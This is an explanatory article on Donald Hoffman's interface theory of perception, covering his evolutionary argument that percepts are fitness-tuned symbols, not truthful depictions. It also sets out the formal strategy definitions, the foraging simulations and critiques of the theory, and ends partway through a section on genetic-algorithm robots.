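# Donald Hoffman's interface theory of perception and the claim that qualia are symbols

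## What does it mean to ask whether we see the world as it is?

The interface theory of perception, whose main proponent is the American psychologist Donald Hoffman, is a theory in cognitive science about how the things we perceive relate to the world that exists whether or not anyone perceives it. Most vision scientists think human perception is broadly accurate, because ancestors who saw the world accurately left more descendants. Hoffman thinks natural selection favoured perception that guides useful action, and that the colours, shapes and even the space we perceive probably resemble nothing in the world that causes them. On his account, qualia, the felt qualities of experience, work as symbols that stand for something without resembling it, as a desktop icon stands for a file.

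### The beetle and the bottle

Hoffman has used the Australian jewel beetle to introduce the idea. The beetle is golden-brown and about four centimetres long, and the males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are large and cannot fly. In September 1981 two entomologists, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, saw males near Dongara in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded "stubbies", which are squat brown beer bottles. Crew's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* describes a small test that followed, in which the two men put four stubbies on open ground. Within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted males, and six males mounted the bottles in all. According to WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the males stayed until the entomologists removed them, and one held on while ants bit his genitals.

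The beer did not attract the beetles, since the bottles were dry. Males ignored bottles of other shades. The brown of a stubbie is close to that of the beetle's wing-cases, and the dimpled glass near the base reflects light much as the tiny bumps on the wing-cases do. Rentz named the colour as the main attraction in an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*. Hoffman (2009), in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, puts more weight on size and classes the bottle as a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural one. *This beetle’s misplaced affection has deadly consequences* (Van Den Berg, 2021) includes a photograph of beetles on a bottle at Shark Bay, so the behaviour is not limited to Dongara.

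The rule the male follows normally works. Before people littered the roadside, a large, shiny, brown, dimpled thing on the ground was very probably a female, and a male lost little by an occasional mistake because, as Gwynne told Live Science, sperm takes little to produce. But when the rule fails, the male can't tell from his experience. Dragonflies make a similar mistake. They find water for their eggs by looking for horizontally polarised reflections, but they also lay on oil slicks and shiny tombstones, where the eggs die. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash point out in *The interface theory of perception* (2015) that these surfaces sometimes reflect such light more strongly than water does.

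In his retellings of the beetle story, Hoffman writes that the mistake pushed the species to the brink of extinction, but Gwynne and Rentz wrote in their field report only that bottles "could potentially cause great interference" with mating. He also uses an outdated species name. Gwynne and Rentz identified the beetle as *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, but entomologists now place the Dongara males in *J. saundersii*, which Bellamy and Weir (2008) restored as a separate species in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*.

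More seriously, the story does not by itself prove that the beetle's vision is false. The bottle really is brown, shiny and dimpled. Someone who believes in accurate vision can say that the male sees those features correctly and goes wrong only in treating them as signs of a female. We need more exact terms to decide between the two descriptions.

### The basic terms

A percept is a single perceptual experience, such as seeing a patch of red. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how sugar tastes. When two drivers both call a traffic light red and stop at it, we can still ask how the red looks to each of them, which is a question about their qualia.

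Hoffman and his co-authors use a few more terms in their formal models, which the example of a creature searching for water can illustrate. Each territory it might occupy holds between 0 and 100 units of water. The world states, written W, are the possible conditions of the world that exist independently of the perceiver, in this case the possible amounts of water. The perceptual space, written X, is the set of percepts available to the creature, which has only four: red, yellow, green and blue. Real perceptual spaces differ enormously. In a 2015 commentary on the theory, the vision scientist Jan Koenderink gives the example of the female tick, for whom a mammal is just the smell of butyric acid and a feeling of warmth.

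A perceptual strategy is a mapping from world states to percepts, P: W → X. Without noise, it assigns each world state exactly one percept, though many world states may share a percept. With noise, it assigns each world state a set of probabilities, so that 50 units of water might look green six times in ten and yellow the other four. The models require the probability of a percept to follow from the probabilities of the world states that produce it. If all amounts of water from 0 to 100 units are equally common and everything up to 25 units looks red, the creature will see red a quarter of the time.

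Some strategies also preserve the order among the amounts. Suppose the colours are ranked red < yellow < green < blue, and 0–25 units look red, 25–50 yellow, 50–75 green and 75–100 blue. A larger amount then never gets a lower-ranked colour than a smaller one, so the strategy is a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism. The map loses detail, since 55 and 70 units both look green, but a creature that sees green can still infer that the territory holds between 50 and 75 units, with a best estimate of 62.5. A strategy that showed red for both the driest and the wettest territories, and other colours for those in between, would not preserve the order.

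Veridical means true to the world. In the formal models, a strategy is veridical to the extent that it preserves the world's structure, which doesn't require green to resemble 60 units of water. The psychologist Stephen Palmer, whose textbook *Vision Science* (1999) Hoffman often criticizes, uses the word more loosely for perception that is "consistent with the actual state of affairs in the environment". Hoffman and colleagues separate two questions that this looser usage combines, whether our percepts form a vocabulary that could describe the world at all and whether particular percepts describe it correctly. Someone who judges a tree to be 25 metres away when it is 30 metres away has made an error that a tape measure will correct. If the world contained no distances, no measurement would help, because distance would be the wrong kind of thing to report. Hoffman believes that our percepts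 of space fail in this more fundamental way.

The last piece is the payoff function, a rule giving the fitness that a creature gains from each world state. Fitness means success in surviving and leaving offspring. Hoffman's 2018 handbook chapter, *The Interface Theory of Perception*, uses raw beef as an example. The beef adds to the fitness of a hungry cheetah that wants to eat. It adds nothing for a sated cheetah that wants to mate, or for a cow, whatever the cow is doing. The payoff from the same beef therefore depends on the kind of creature, its condition and its action.

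The payoff from water peaks at around 50 units and falls on either side, since too little means thirst and too much means drowning. A territory with 30 units therefore has the same payoff as one with 70. A creature that could see only the amount of water would know something different about a territory from one that could see only the payoff, and Hoffman's argument depends on this difference.

### The view Hoffman opposes

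A simple evolutionary argument supports the opposing view. Animals act on what they perceive, so those that perceive wrongly tend to act wrongly and leave fewer offspring. Over thousands of generations, the genes for more accurate perception should have spread. As Palmer puts it, "vision is useful precisely because it is so accurate". The neuroscientist David Marr, whose 1982 book set much of the agenda for computational research on vision, held that we compute properties of "the real visible surfaces out there". Nobody on this side thinks human sight is complete, since we see only light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres and misjudge very large and very small things. Their claim is about middle-sized objects in ordinary conditions.

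Defenders of accurate perception also accept that evolution produces crude shortcuts. Marr thought that a frog detects small, moving, black spots of about the right size and does not perceive a fly as such. He also thought that the housefly has no real conception of a surface, and noted that it will sometimes chase a falling leaf. So Marr could easily have accepted the jewel beetle example. He differed from Hoffman about humans, because he believed that visual systems had gradually evolved to represent more objective aspects of the world and that ours had gone a long way towards doing so. Hoffman and his co-authors ask why selection should have treated us differently from the frog. In 2009 Hoffman quoted the evolutionary theorist Robert Trivers against the idea that selection favours ever more accurate images of the world, but in 2015 Hoffman and his co-authors quoted Trivers as a believer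 in accurate senses. The two passages are compatible, because the first is about self-deception, which keeps certain facts and motives out of consciousness, and the second is about the sense organs.

The most exact version of the standard view comes from Bayesian vision science, which treats seeing as a problem of inference. The image on the retina never settles what is in front of the eye. An elliptical outline, for instance, could come from a round plate at a slant or from an oval plate seen face on. The visual system has to weigh the possibilities, and Bayes' theorem says how:

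P(W | I) = P(I | W) × P(W) / P(I)

Here I is the image and W a possible state of the world. P(W) is the prior, the probability of that state before the image arrives. P(I | W) is the likelihood, the probability that such a state would produce such an image. P(I) only scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that nine plates in ten are round and the rest are oval, and that a round plate gives this outline in 20% of views and an oval plate in 40%. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the round plate and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the oval one, so the probability that the plate is round is 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82%. We see a round plate at a slant, and we are usually right if the prior and the likelihood fit the world.

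Wilson Geisler and Randy Diehl, two perception researchers, proposed measuring whether a visual system's assumptions fit the world. For an animal that looks for fruit among leaves, researchers would record the light in its habitat and the way fruit and foliage reflect it, and take the priors and likelihoods from those records. Hoffman objects that this procedure is circular. He imagines a robot whose vision system assumes that the world contains many rigid objects. To check the assumption, its builders send the robot out to look, and it reports that it has found many rigid objects. Hoffman argues that human scientists are in the same position, because they read their measurements through a visual system that already has its own assumptions. In his view, other senses and scientific instruments don't solve the problem, since they have built-in assumptions too.

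This is a good argument against treating such measurements as independent proof. It does not show that the priors are false, because a visual system with perfectly correct priors would face the same circularity. It also does not explain why a laser rangefinder and a pair of hands, which work in very different ways, agree about the width of a table. Their agreement is at least some reason to think that the table has a width. Hoffman replies that agreement among observers shows only that their assumptions agree. He needs a separate argument to get from "we cannot check" to "we are probably wrong", and he looks for it in evolution.

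### Primary and secondary qualities

The standard view has never required that every felt quality copy something in the world. Democritus, in the fifth century BC, held that sweet and bitter, hot and cold, and colour exist by convention, and that in reality there are only atoms and void. Galileo wrote in 1623 that tastes, odours and colours reside in consciousness and would vanish without living creatures. In 1690 John Locke gave the distinction the names it still has. Shape, size and motion are primary qualities, and our ideas of them resemble what is in the object. Colour and taste are secondary qualities, which are only powers in the object, due to the arrangement of its parts, to produce such experiences in us. Hoffman and colleagues report that most Bayesian vision researchers still treat perceived shape as normally true to the object but deny that colour is an objective property. Hoffman's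 view of colour therefore adds little to what many of his colleagues already believe. He disagrees with them mainly about shape, size, motion and space, which he thinks are no more objective than colour. Leibniz and Kant had held this before him, and in the nineteenth century the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz treated sensations as signs. Koenderink, who sympathises with the theory, calls its basic notions "hardly revolutionary". The new element is the attempt to derive them from natural selection with mathematical models.

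### Hoffman's change of mind

Hoffman at first held the view he later rejected. By the dates in his *Vita* (Hoffman, 2018), he received a doctorate in computational psychology in 1983 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Marr was one of his supervisors, and joined the University of California, Irvine, the same year. That year he also published an article on visual illusions in *Scientific American*, in which he asked how the visual system manages to "remain true to the real world" as it interprets images. In the 2009 chapter he lists that sentence as an example of the view he had come to reject.

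In 2008 the website Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about. Hoffman wrote in a short essay that he used to think perception was useful to the extent that it was veridical, and now thought it "useful because it is not veridical". His theoretical reason was that selection rewards reproduction and that shortcuts can save time and energy. His empirical reason was that mimicry, camouflage, mating errors and supernormal stimuli are everywhere in nature, and all of them exploit percepts that are not true. His doubts began before the essay. He gave a lecture in 1995 titled "What You See Is What You Beget", and in 2002 he published a paper with two co-authors that asked whether vision constructs its world or reconstructs it.

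The 2009 chapter set out the theory at length and included a first set of evolutionary games, in which simulated animals compete for territory. In these games, much of the advantage of less truthful perception came from the effort saved by gathering less information. Hoffman published a paper on simulations with Justin Mark and Brian Marion in 2010, and around the same time an essay on sensory experiences as "cryptic symbols". The 2015 paper, written with the vision scientist Manish Singh and the mathematician Chetan Prakash, added formal definitions and a theorem about space-time, and was accompanied by published commentaries. By the 2018 handbook chapter, Hoffman was making the stronger claim that truthful perception never outcompetes a fitness-tuned rival of equal complexity, which did not depend on saving effort.

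Donald Hoffman's book for general readers, *The Case Against Reality*, appeared in 2019. The reviewer in Physics World's *Reality check* picked out its most startling consequence, that the tomato on your plate ceases to exist when you look away, and so do neurons and the Sun. Hoffman, now professor emeritus at UC Irvine, was still arguing the case in a long interview that the university's *What's outside the simulation with Donald Hoffman?* publicised in May 2026.

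## What does the interface theory claim?

Hoffman and colleagues sort perceptual strategies into five kinds, according to how closely percepts match the world. They hold that evolution almost always produces the kind that matches it least, in humans and all other creatures.

### Five kinds of perceptual strategy

A naïve realist strategy is the most demanding. The percepts are the world states (X = W), and the mapping P is an isomorphism, which pairs world states and percepts one to one and preserves all structure. A creature with this strategy would perceive all of reality, including every wavelength of light and the insides of solid objects. Nobody thinks any animal perceives like this, and the authors include it for completeness.

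In a strong critical realist strategy, the percepts are only a part of the world (X ⊂ W), but P is an isomorphism on that part. Hoffman and his coauthors give the example of the American psychologist James Gibson, who founded the ecological approach to vision. Gibson held that animals directly see affordances, his term for what their surroundings offer them for good or ill. For instance, a person sees that a stone is throwable, and it really is.

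In a weak critical realist strategy, the percepts X need not be a subset of the world W, but P must still be a homomorphism that preserves all structures. The ranked colours in the water example fit this strategy, since no amount of water is itself red or green, but a higher-ranked colour always means more water. The authors introduce this strategy because of metamers, which are physically different lights or surfaces that look the same colour. If many different surfaces look the same red, the red is hard to identify with any one physical property, but the relations among colours might still mirror relations among surfaces.

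A hybrid realist strategy is a weak critical realist strategy in which some percepts are parts of the world. Formally, X has a subset X̂ ⊂ W, and P is an isomorphism on that subset. On this view, a tomato's roundness belongs to the world but its redness does not. The vision scientist Zygmunt Pizlo defends a strong version. According to Hoffman's 2018 handbook chapter, Pizlo holds that we see the true shapes, sizes and positions of objects.

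An interface strategy only requires that P, the map from world states to percepts, be measurable. This formalizes the rule that the probabilities of percepts follow from those of world states. If tasting chocolate is a perceptual event, then so is not tasting chocolate, and two events can combine into a third, such as tasting chocolate while feeling water. For every such event E, there must be a definite set of world states that produce it, written P⁻¹(E). For example, a creature might see blue in territories with about 50 units of water, green on either side of that, then yellow, and red for anything up to 12 units or from 88 upwards. Its colours would rank territories correctly by payoff but not by amount of water.

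Measurability is such a weak condition that the four realist kinds of strategy are interface strategies too. Hoffman's theory is therefore about strict interface strategies, which are the interface strategies that are not weak critical realist.

These labels come from the authors' manuscript. In print, they renamed some of the kinds, using "omniscient realist" for X = W, "naïve realist" for X ⊂ W, and "critical realist" for the weak version. Readers can easily confuse the kinds when moving between the papers.

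### The thesis

According to the interface theory of perception, the perceptual strategies of all organisms, including humans, are generically strict interface strategies. Hoffman and his coauthors take this to mean that none of our percepts are parts of the world and that no relations among our percepts hold in the world, apart from those needed for probability. "Generically" means in all but a vanishingly small set of cases, where fitness happens to track some feature of the world. They base the claim on simulated evolutionary competitions and on theorems.

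Hoffman thinks that colour, shape, space and time are the wrong vocabulary for describing any part of reality. His thesis is easy to confuse with the familiar point that we see only a slice of reality, but he rejects that reading.

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected that the classification makes accurate perception absurdly hard to achieve, because nobody who believes in accurate perception thinks a percept is identical with the external thing. In *Probing the interface theory of perception*, their reply to commentaries, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) agreed that accurate perception doesn't require X ⊂ W. They count a weak critical realist as fully veridical, and they say weak critical realists also lose in their simulations.

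That answers Cohen on identity, but the definitions raise another difficulty. A weak critical realist must preserve all the structure of the world, so a strategy can fail the test by losing only some of it, whereas the authors conclude that our percepts preserve none of it. The creature that sees red in both very dry and very wet territories preserves some. It loses the order of the amounts of water but keeps some of their nearness, because two territories with almost the same amount always look the same colour or neighbouring colours. Evidence that selection favours this creature would therefore show that percepts need not preserve all the structure of the world, but not that they preserve none of it.

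### Icons, files and snakes

The theory takes its name from a comparison with a computer's desktop interface. Suppose the icon for a text file is blue and rectangular and sits in the upper right corner of the screen. The file itself is not blue or rectangular, and it is not in the upper right corner of the computer. The icon lets the user do things with the file, such as delete it by dragging the icon to the trash or copy it by dragging the icon to an external drive. Writing an email by working directly with voltages and magnetic fields would be impractical, so the desktop is useful partly because it hides them. In Hoffman's comparison, space and time as we perceive them are the desktop, and physical objects are the icons.

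Hoffman and colleagues admit a weakness in the desktop comparison. If one folder icon sits inside another on the screen, the real folders are nested in the same way, so an ordinary desktop preserves some of the computer's structure. It does this because users need to know which folder holds which file. The authors reply that the comparison is only an aid to intuition and that the theory depends on its formal definition. That is fair, but the folders still show that an interface can hide most of a system and be accurate about particular relations. Human perception might be an interface of that sort.

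Hoffman says we should take our perceptions seriously but not literally, as we do the icons on a computer desktop. He wouldn't carelessly drag a blue file icon to the trash, because he could lose months of work, but he doesn't think the file itself is blue. He gives the same explanation for why he wouldn't pick up a rattlesnake, even though he thinks the snake is only an icon, and it applies to cliffs too. On his view, we have such percepts because people who ignored them tended to die young, and this is so whether or not anything in the world is long, brown and coiled. Hoffman thinks Samuel Johnson wrongly inferred that we should take perceptions literally because we must take them seriously, when he kicked a stone to refute George Berkeley's view that things exist only in being perceived.

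When everyone who looks sees a snake, Hoffman takes this to show only that members of one species perceive alike. He and his coauthors agree that two friends are more likely to meet when each knows the truth about where the other is, but they call this a truth about the interface, like the location of an icon on a screen.

These replies show that danger, agreement and successful meetings don't logically prove that percepts are literally true. But defenders of accurate perception can say that a real snake is the simplest explanation of why these things fit together, just as a real table is the simplest explanation of why a rangefinder and a pair of hands give matching measurements. The desktop comparison doesn't supply a better explanation.

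### How a creature can act in a world it does not know

If percepts don't mirror the world, it may seem a mystery that we can catch a ball. The authors' answer is a model that they call the perception-decision-action loop. It adds to W and X a set of possible actions, G, and connects the three sets with three mappings:

- Perception, P, takes the state of the world to a percept.
- Decision, D, takes the percept to an action.
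- Action, A, takes the action and the current state of the world to a new state of the world, which produces the next percept.

Each mapping can involve chance, in which case it gives probabilities instead of a single result. The authors define a perceiving agent as X, G, P, D and A, plus a counter that goes up by one with each new percept.

An example shows how the loop works. A thirsty creature has two percepts, red and green, and two actions, staying put and walking. It sees red and walks. Something it can't observe changes in the world, and then it sees green and its thirst eases. Over many trials, walking turns red into green eight times in ten, but staying put does so only once in ten. The creature comes to walk whenever it sees red, which is a change in D.

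The creature has learnt the combined effect of A followed by P, which leads from an action to the next percept, but not A or P separately. In one possible world, red means dry ground, green means wet ground, and walking carries the creature from one to the other. In another, the creature never leaves its spot. Red means that the water is far too low or far too high, green means that the level is moderate, and moving its legs works a sluice that brings the level back towards the middle. If the probabilities are the same in both worlds, the creature learns the same rule, does equally well, and cannot tell from its experience which world it lives in. Natural selection can also improve decision mappings over many generations, because creatures with worse ones leave fewer offspring.

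Hoffman and colleagues require that the same actions have regular consequences and that perception and action fit together coherently. If the creature in the example saw red in many kinds of situation that responded to walking in unpredictable ways, it would learn nothing. Its percepts therefore have to carry information about how the world will respond to its actions, even if they carry no other information about what the world is like.

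The vision scientist Barton Anderson doubted that this is enough for creatures that must keep something in balance, such as the salt in their bodies. If too little salt and too much salt produce the same percept, the creature can't tell whether to look for more or avoid it. In their reply to commentaries, Hoffman and colleagues answered that it can try one action, then continue or turn back depending on whether things get better or worse. They pointed out that researchers in machine learning already study agents that learn only from rewards, without observing the state of the world. People likewise learned to eat eggs and avoid poison ivy long before anyone had heard of vitamins or amino acids. They also cited megapodes, birds that live independently from the day they hatch, as evidence that inherited perception can be good enough without further learning.

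So Anderson was wrong if he meant that balance is impossible without knowledge of the true amounts. But a creature that relies on trial and error sometimes makes a wrong move first, which may be fatal in a flood or a desert, while one that can see whether it has too much or too little salt goes the right way at once. Whether a creature should use some of its limited percepts on that distinction depends on how often it matters.

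### What counts as an illusion

Vision textbooks define an illusion as a percept that departs from reality because one of the visual system's usual assumptions has failed. If no percepts match reality, every percept would be an illusion, and the word would be useless. Hoffman therefore redefines an illusion as "an unadaptive perception that most normal perceivers have in certain unusual contexts". A hallucination is also unadaptive, but only one person or a few people have it, and it need not depend on the context.

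The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. It is an illusion on the textbook definition because the page is flat and nothing on it moves. It is an illusion on Hoffman's definition because we see a solid that we could normally grasp, but a grasp would fail here, and because we see flips in depth that would normally require us to change our grip. Nobody reaches for the cube because the slightly different views from our two eyes guide us to handle a flat page, and we trust that guidance more.

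Taste is a better example for Hoffman. Miraculin, a protein in the red berries of a plant called *Richadella dulcifica*, makes sour foods taste sweet for more than an hour. Hoffman and his co-authors ask what the "true" taste of a molecule could be, given that dung presumably tastes different to pigs and rabbits than it does to us. On their account, we don't need to know the true taste to call the sweetness illusory. It is illusory because it would lead an animal short of sugar to choose the wrong food. Defenders of the textbook definition can account for this by saying that sweetness normally indicates sugar and here indicates it wrongly, but then they are judging a taste by what it is useful for detecting, which is close to Hoffman's own approach.

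The new definition works less well when nothing practical is at stake. The moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead, which has probably never affected anyone's survival or reproduction. The effect is still a standard example of an illusion because the moon's angular size hardly changes. In their manuscript, the authors planned to recognise a weaker sort of illusion, in which percepts disagree with measurements, and they need it for cases like this one. This weaker sort is very close to the textbook idea, except that the authors don't believe measurements reveal the world either.

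### No public objects

Hoffman and his co-authors accept that there are no public physical objects, a consequence that most people would treat as a refutation of the theory. They say that when you and I look at your car, the car I experience is one thing and the car you experience is another. In their view, we both interact with the same reality, which exists whether or not either of us perceives it, but that reality is not a car and doesn't resemble one.

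They compare this with two players, one in California and one in New York, who compete in an online game to steal a Porsche. Each player sees a Porsche on the screen, but behind the screens there is only code and circuitry. The players can still talk about "the Porsche" because they see similar enough things. People can discuss their migraines in the same way, although headaches are private. Theft is still a crime on this view, because a thief changes reality in a way that harms the owner.

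It follows that objects have no position, shape or other physical property when nobody perceives them, and that they have no causal powers. A bat doesn't make a ball fly any more than the movement of an icon across the screen deletes a file. The same goes for neurons, so Hoffman denies that brain activity causes behaviour or conscious experience. He accepts that most research can safely assume that it does, but thinks the assumption has blocked progress on explaining consciousness. At about three months, babies begin to believe that a doll hidden behind a pillow still exists. Hoffman and his co-authors call this belief an adaptive fiction, which evolution gave us because it helps us keep track of things that go out of sight.

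The theory also applies to physical measurements. Psychologists usually describe the loudness of a sound as a subjective response to an objective quantity, the amplitude of the sound wave. For Hoffman, sound waves are also part of the interface because they travel through space and time, so a law that relates amplitude to loudness connects two levels of the interface.

Hoffman thinks that physics can test his claim about unperceived objects and that the claim has passed. He cites experiments that violate Bell's inequalities, which limit how strongly measurements on separated particles can agree if the particles carry definite properties and no influence travels faster than light. The violations show that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. In the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have positions, observed or not, and the theory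 fits the same experiments by allowing instantaneous influences between distant particles. The results are therefore compatible with Hoffman's claim but do not establish it. They also concern particles under careful laboratory control, and extending them to cars and neurons would take much more argument.

### Gibson, sense-data and idealism

Like Hoffman, Gibson thought that perception serves action and that evolution explains it. The main difference is that Gibson took affordances to be features of the world, so that a stone of the right size is throwable even if nobody is there to throw it. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, whom Hoffman and colleagues regard as closer to their own view, held that a stone appears throwable only to someone who is looking for something to throw. Gibson also thought that we perceive things directly, without processing information. Hoffman and colleagues object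 that he could not then explain illusions. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had raised a similar objection in 1981, and Michael Turvey and three fellow ecological psychologists answered them at length that year. A follower of Gibson can also reject Hoffman's model because separating W from X already assumes that perceiving consists in having inner states that the world causes.

Hoffman and his co-authors also distinguish their view from the "bag of tricks" account of vision, which the psychologists Myron Braunstein and Vilayanur Ramachandran proposed in the 1980s. On that account, evolution gave us a collection of rough shortcuts that still recover useful facts about a real physical world.

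Philosophers are more likely to be reminded of sense-data. In G. E. Moore's early twentieth-century version, a person who sees a tomato is directly aware of a private object, the sense-datum, which has exactly the properties it appears to have. Some philosophers added that a speckled sense-datum must have a precise number of speckles, and some treated our knowledge of sense-data as the certain foundation of all other knowledge. Hoffman and his co-authors reject all this. Moore separates the act of awareness from its object, but they take a percept to be simply an aspect of the perceiver's mind. They also don't treat percepts as a foundation for knowledge. They acknowledge that this is only their interpretation of the mathematics and that it may be wrong, as Erwin Schrödinger's was when he took the waves in his equation to be waves of matter.

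The interface theory differs from Moore's view, but this removes only some of the old objections to sense-data. Critics also complained that sense-data would cut us off from the world and lead to scepticism or idealism, the view that reality is mental. The interface theory cuts us off more thoroughly, since many believers in sense-data thought that sense-data were arranged at least roughly as physical things are.

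The authors deny that the theory is a form of idealism, because it assumes nothing about W except that its states have probabilities. Conscious realism, on which W consists of conscious agents, is a separate hypothesis that Hoffman adds. A critic in the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* thinks that the theory ends in solipsism, the view that we can know only that our own minds exist. Hoffman's formal definitions rule out the stronger view that only one's own mind exists, because he defines W as everything apart from the perceiver and assumes that it isn't empty. They don't answer the critic's charge, which is about knowledge, because under the theory we can know very little about W except that it exists and affects us in regular ways.

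It is also hard to be neutral about W and still be sure that it contains no cars. If our percepts preserve none of the world's structure, then seeing a car is no evidence that the world contains anything like a car, but the world might still contain such a thing. Similarly, a stopped clock is no evidence about the time, but it may happen to show the right time. In their reply to commentaries, Hoffman and colleagues say only that the world "almost surely" lacks colours, shapes and locations in space. Even that claim requires them to assume that our percepts would match few of the ways the world might be, and a theory that is neutral about W gives them no way to count those possibilities.

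## Why do truthful perceivers lose in the simulations?

Hoffman's case that evolution favours strict interface strategies began with computer simulations. In these, creatures with different perceptual strategies compete for resources, and those that gain more fitness leave more offspring. The programmer knows the simulated world completely and can therefore tell how truthfully each creature perceives it.

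### Evolutionary games

Evolutionary game theory studies competition in which a strategy's success can depend on how common its rivals are. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of hunter-gatherers who share their food. People who only eat what others bring home do well while most people hunt, but if nobody hunts, everybody starves.

The standard model assumes an infinite population. Every player has a fixed strategy and meets others at random, and the payoff from each meeting counts as offspring. Let aᵢⱼ be the payoff that strategy i earns against strategy j, and xⱼ the share of the population that uses j. Strategy i then earns fᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼaᵢⱼ on average, and the whole population earns φ = Σᵢ xᵢfᵢ. The replicator equation gives the rate at which each share changes:

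dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)

A strategy spreads when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. With two strategies, the outcome depends on four payoffs, where aᵢⱼ is what strategy i gets against strategy j. If strategy 1 gets more than strategy 2 against both opponents (a₁₁ > a₂₁ and a₁₂ > a₂₂), it takes over whatever the starting shares. If each strategy does better than the other when the other is common, the two coexist. If each does better when it is itself common, the one that starts out common enough takes over.

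### Foraging for food

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, applied this model to foraging. In their simplest game, two players choose in turn among three territories, each holding a random amount of food from 1 to 100, and a player's payoff is the food it gets. A player called "truth" sees the exact amounts. A player called "simple" sees a territory as green if its food exceeds some boundary and as red otherwise, and takes a green territory if it can. Seeing less takes less time, so simple always chooses before truth. Both players also use energy for each bit of information, and truth needs about 20 bits to view all the territories, while simple needs three.

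Simple does best with its boundary at 100/√3, or about 58 units. The formulas in the 2010 article then give these average payoffs, before any energy cost:

| | Against simple | Against truth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple earns | 59.2 | 69.7 |
| Truth earns | 55.1 | 63.0 |

The simple strategy earns more than the truth strategy against either opponent, so it drives truth to extinction. Accounting for the energy each strategy uses widens the gap. Truth loses because it arrives second, while the simple strategy arrives first and can choose well enough from a rough look.

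Truth does better in more complex worlds. With seven territories and four unrelated resources, of which simple sees only one, truth wins as long as its costs stay below about 11.6% of its expected payoff. If the four resources rise and fall together, that limit drops to about 1%, because the resource simple sees then predicts the other three.

Simple's two colours still preserve the order of the amounts, since every green territory holds more food than every red one. These games therefore show only that a partly truthful perceiver can beat a fully truthful one, which few vision scientists would dispute. To test interface strategies, Mark and colleagues replaced the steady payoff with a bell curve that peaks at 50 units and has a standard deviation of 20, and added two players with three colours each. The realist's colours follow the order of the amounts, with boundaries chosen to suit that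 payoff as well as possible, and the realist may prefer its middle colour to its highest one. The interface player's colours follow payoff, so red covers both very small and very large amounts.

The truth player won when information was free. Against the interface player, it earned 64.46, compared with 61.77 for another interface player and 59.05 for the realist. When the truth player's information costs equaled 10% of its payoff, it earned only 58.01, while the interface player still earned 61.38. The truth player stopped winning when its costs reached about 4.3% of its payoff. The interface player won once those costs passed 2.8% with 30 territories, or 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory.

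The realist always died out when the interface player was present. It earned about three fewer points than the interface player against every opponent, and cost can't explain this because the two players' costs were the same. Both had only three colours, but the realist had to use them to keep amounts in order, while the interface player could use them to tell good territories from bad ones.

The truthful perceivers' defeat depends heavily on how Mark and colleagues calculated the penalty for using information. They penalized these perceivers for seeing the amounts and also for remembering the worth of each of 100 possible amounts, and by their formula the memory accounts for about three quarters of the total penalty. But the worth follows a bell curve, which can be described with just two numbers, its peak and its width. If truthful perceivers had to remember only those two, the penalty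 per bit could be roughly five times higher before they lost.

Truthful perceivers win when gathering information uses no resources, and this result isn't specific to this game. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) tested all 15 ways of grouping four world states into percepts on three tasks. They made 135 comparisons between a coarse grouping and a finer one that kept all its distinctions and added more. The finer grouping did better in 90 and equally well in 45. A creature can always ignore a distinction it doesn't need, so a coarser perceiver can win only if it uses fewer resources or draws distinctions that the finer one doesn't.

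Mark and colleagues wrote that selection can drive truth to extinction, not that it always does. They also listed factors their simulations left out, including finite populations, changing environments, noisy perception and learning. Hoffman later claimed that truthful perceptions are never fitter than fitness-tuned ones "of equal complexity". That claim doesn't cover a truthful player that sees 100 amounts competing against a simpler one that sees three colours. In the 2010 game, the truthful player won that contest when its extra complexity carried no penalty.

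### Four colours and a bell curve

Hoffman and colleagues use the creature searching for water to show why colours tuned to payoff have an advantage. The truthful version of the creature sees four colours, each covering an equal range of water levels, from red for the driest territories to blue for the wettest. Its yellow and green therefore meet at 50 units, where the payoff is highest.

When this creature sees green, the payoff could be nearly 100 or less than 25, and the range is the same when it sees yellow. Yellow and green therefore give it the same information about payoff. Red and blue are also redundant with each other, so the four colours provide only two useful signals.

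The interface version's colours follow the payoff, from blue near 50 units to red at both extremes. Each colour now has a different average payoff, so all four are useful, but the creature loses almost all its knowledge of the amount. If the colours are symmetrical around 50, its best guess is 50 units whatever colour it sees, with a typical error of about 29 units, the same as if it had not looked. The truthful creature's typical error is about 7 units.

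The gain in fitness is much smaller than this loss of knowledge. Under the bell curve from the 2010 games, with a peak payoff of 100, a creature choosing between two random territories earns about 50 points if it chooses blindly, about 64 with the truthful colours and about 67 with the interface colours.

### Robots that evolve their own colours

In these games the researchers chose the strategies. Hoffman and his collaborators also wanted to know whether evolution would produce truthful perceivers, so they used genetic algorithms, search programs modelled on inheritance, mutation and selection. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had written one in which a robot named Robby collects soda cans on a 10-by-10 grid. Robby sees only his own square and the four next to it. For each of the 243 possible views, his genes specify one of seven actions, such as stepping north or picking up a can.

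Mitchell started with 200 robots with random genes. Each robot took 200 actions in each of 100 random worlds, and robots with higher scores were more likely to become parents. The program cut the genes of two parents at a random point, swapped the pieces and added a few mutations. The early robots walked into walls and grabbed at empty squares, but after 1,000 generations their descendants foraged very well.

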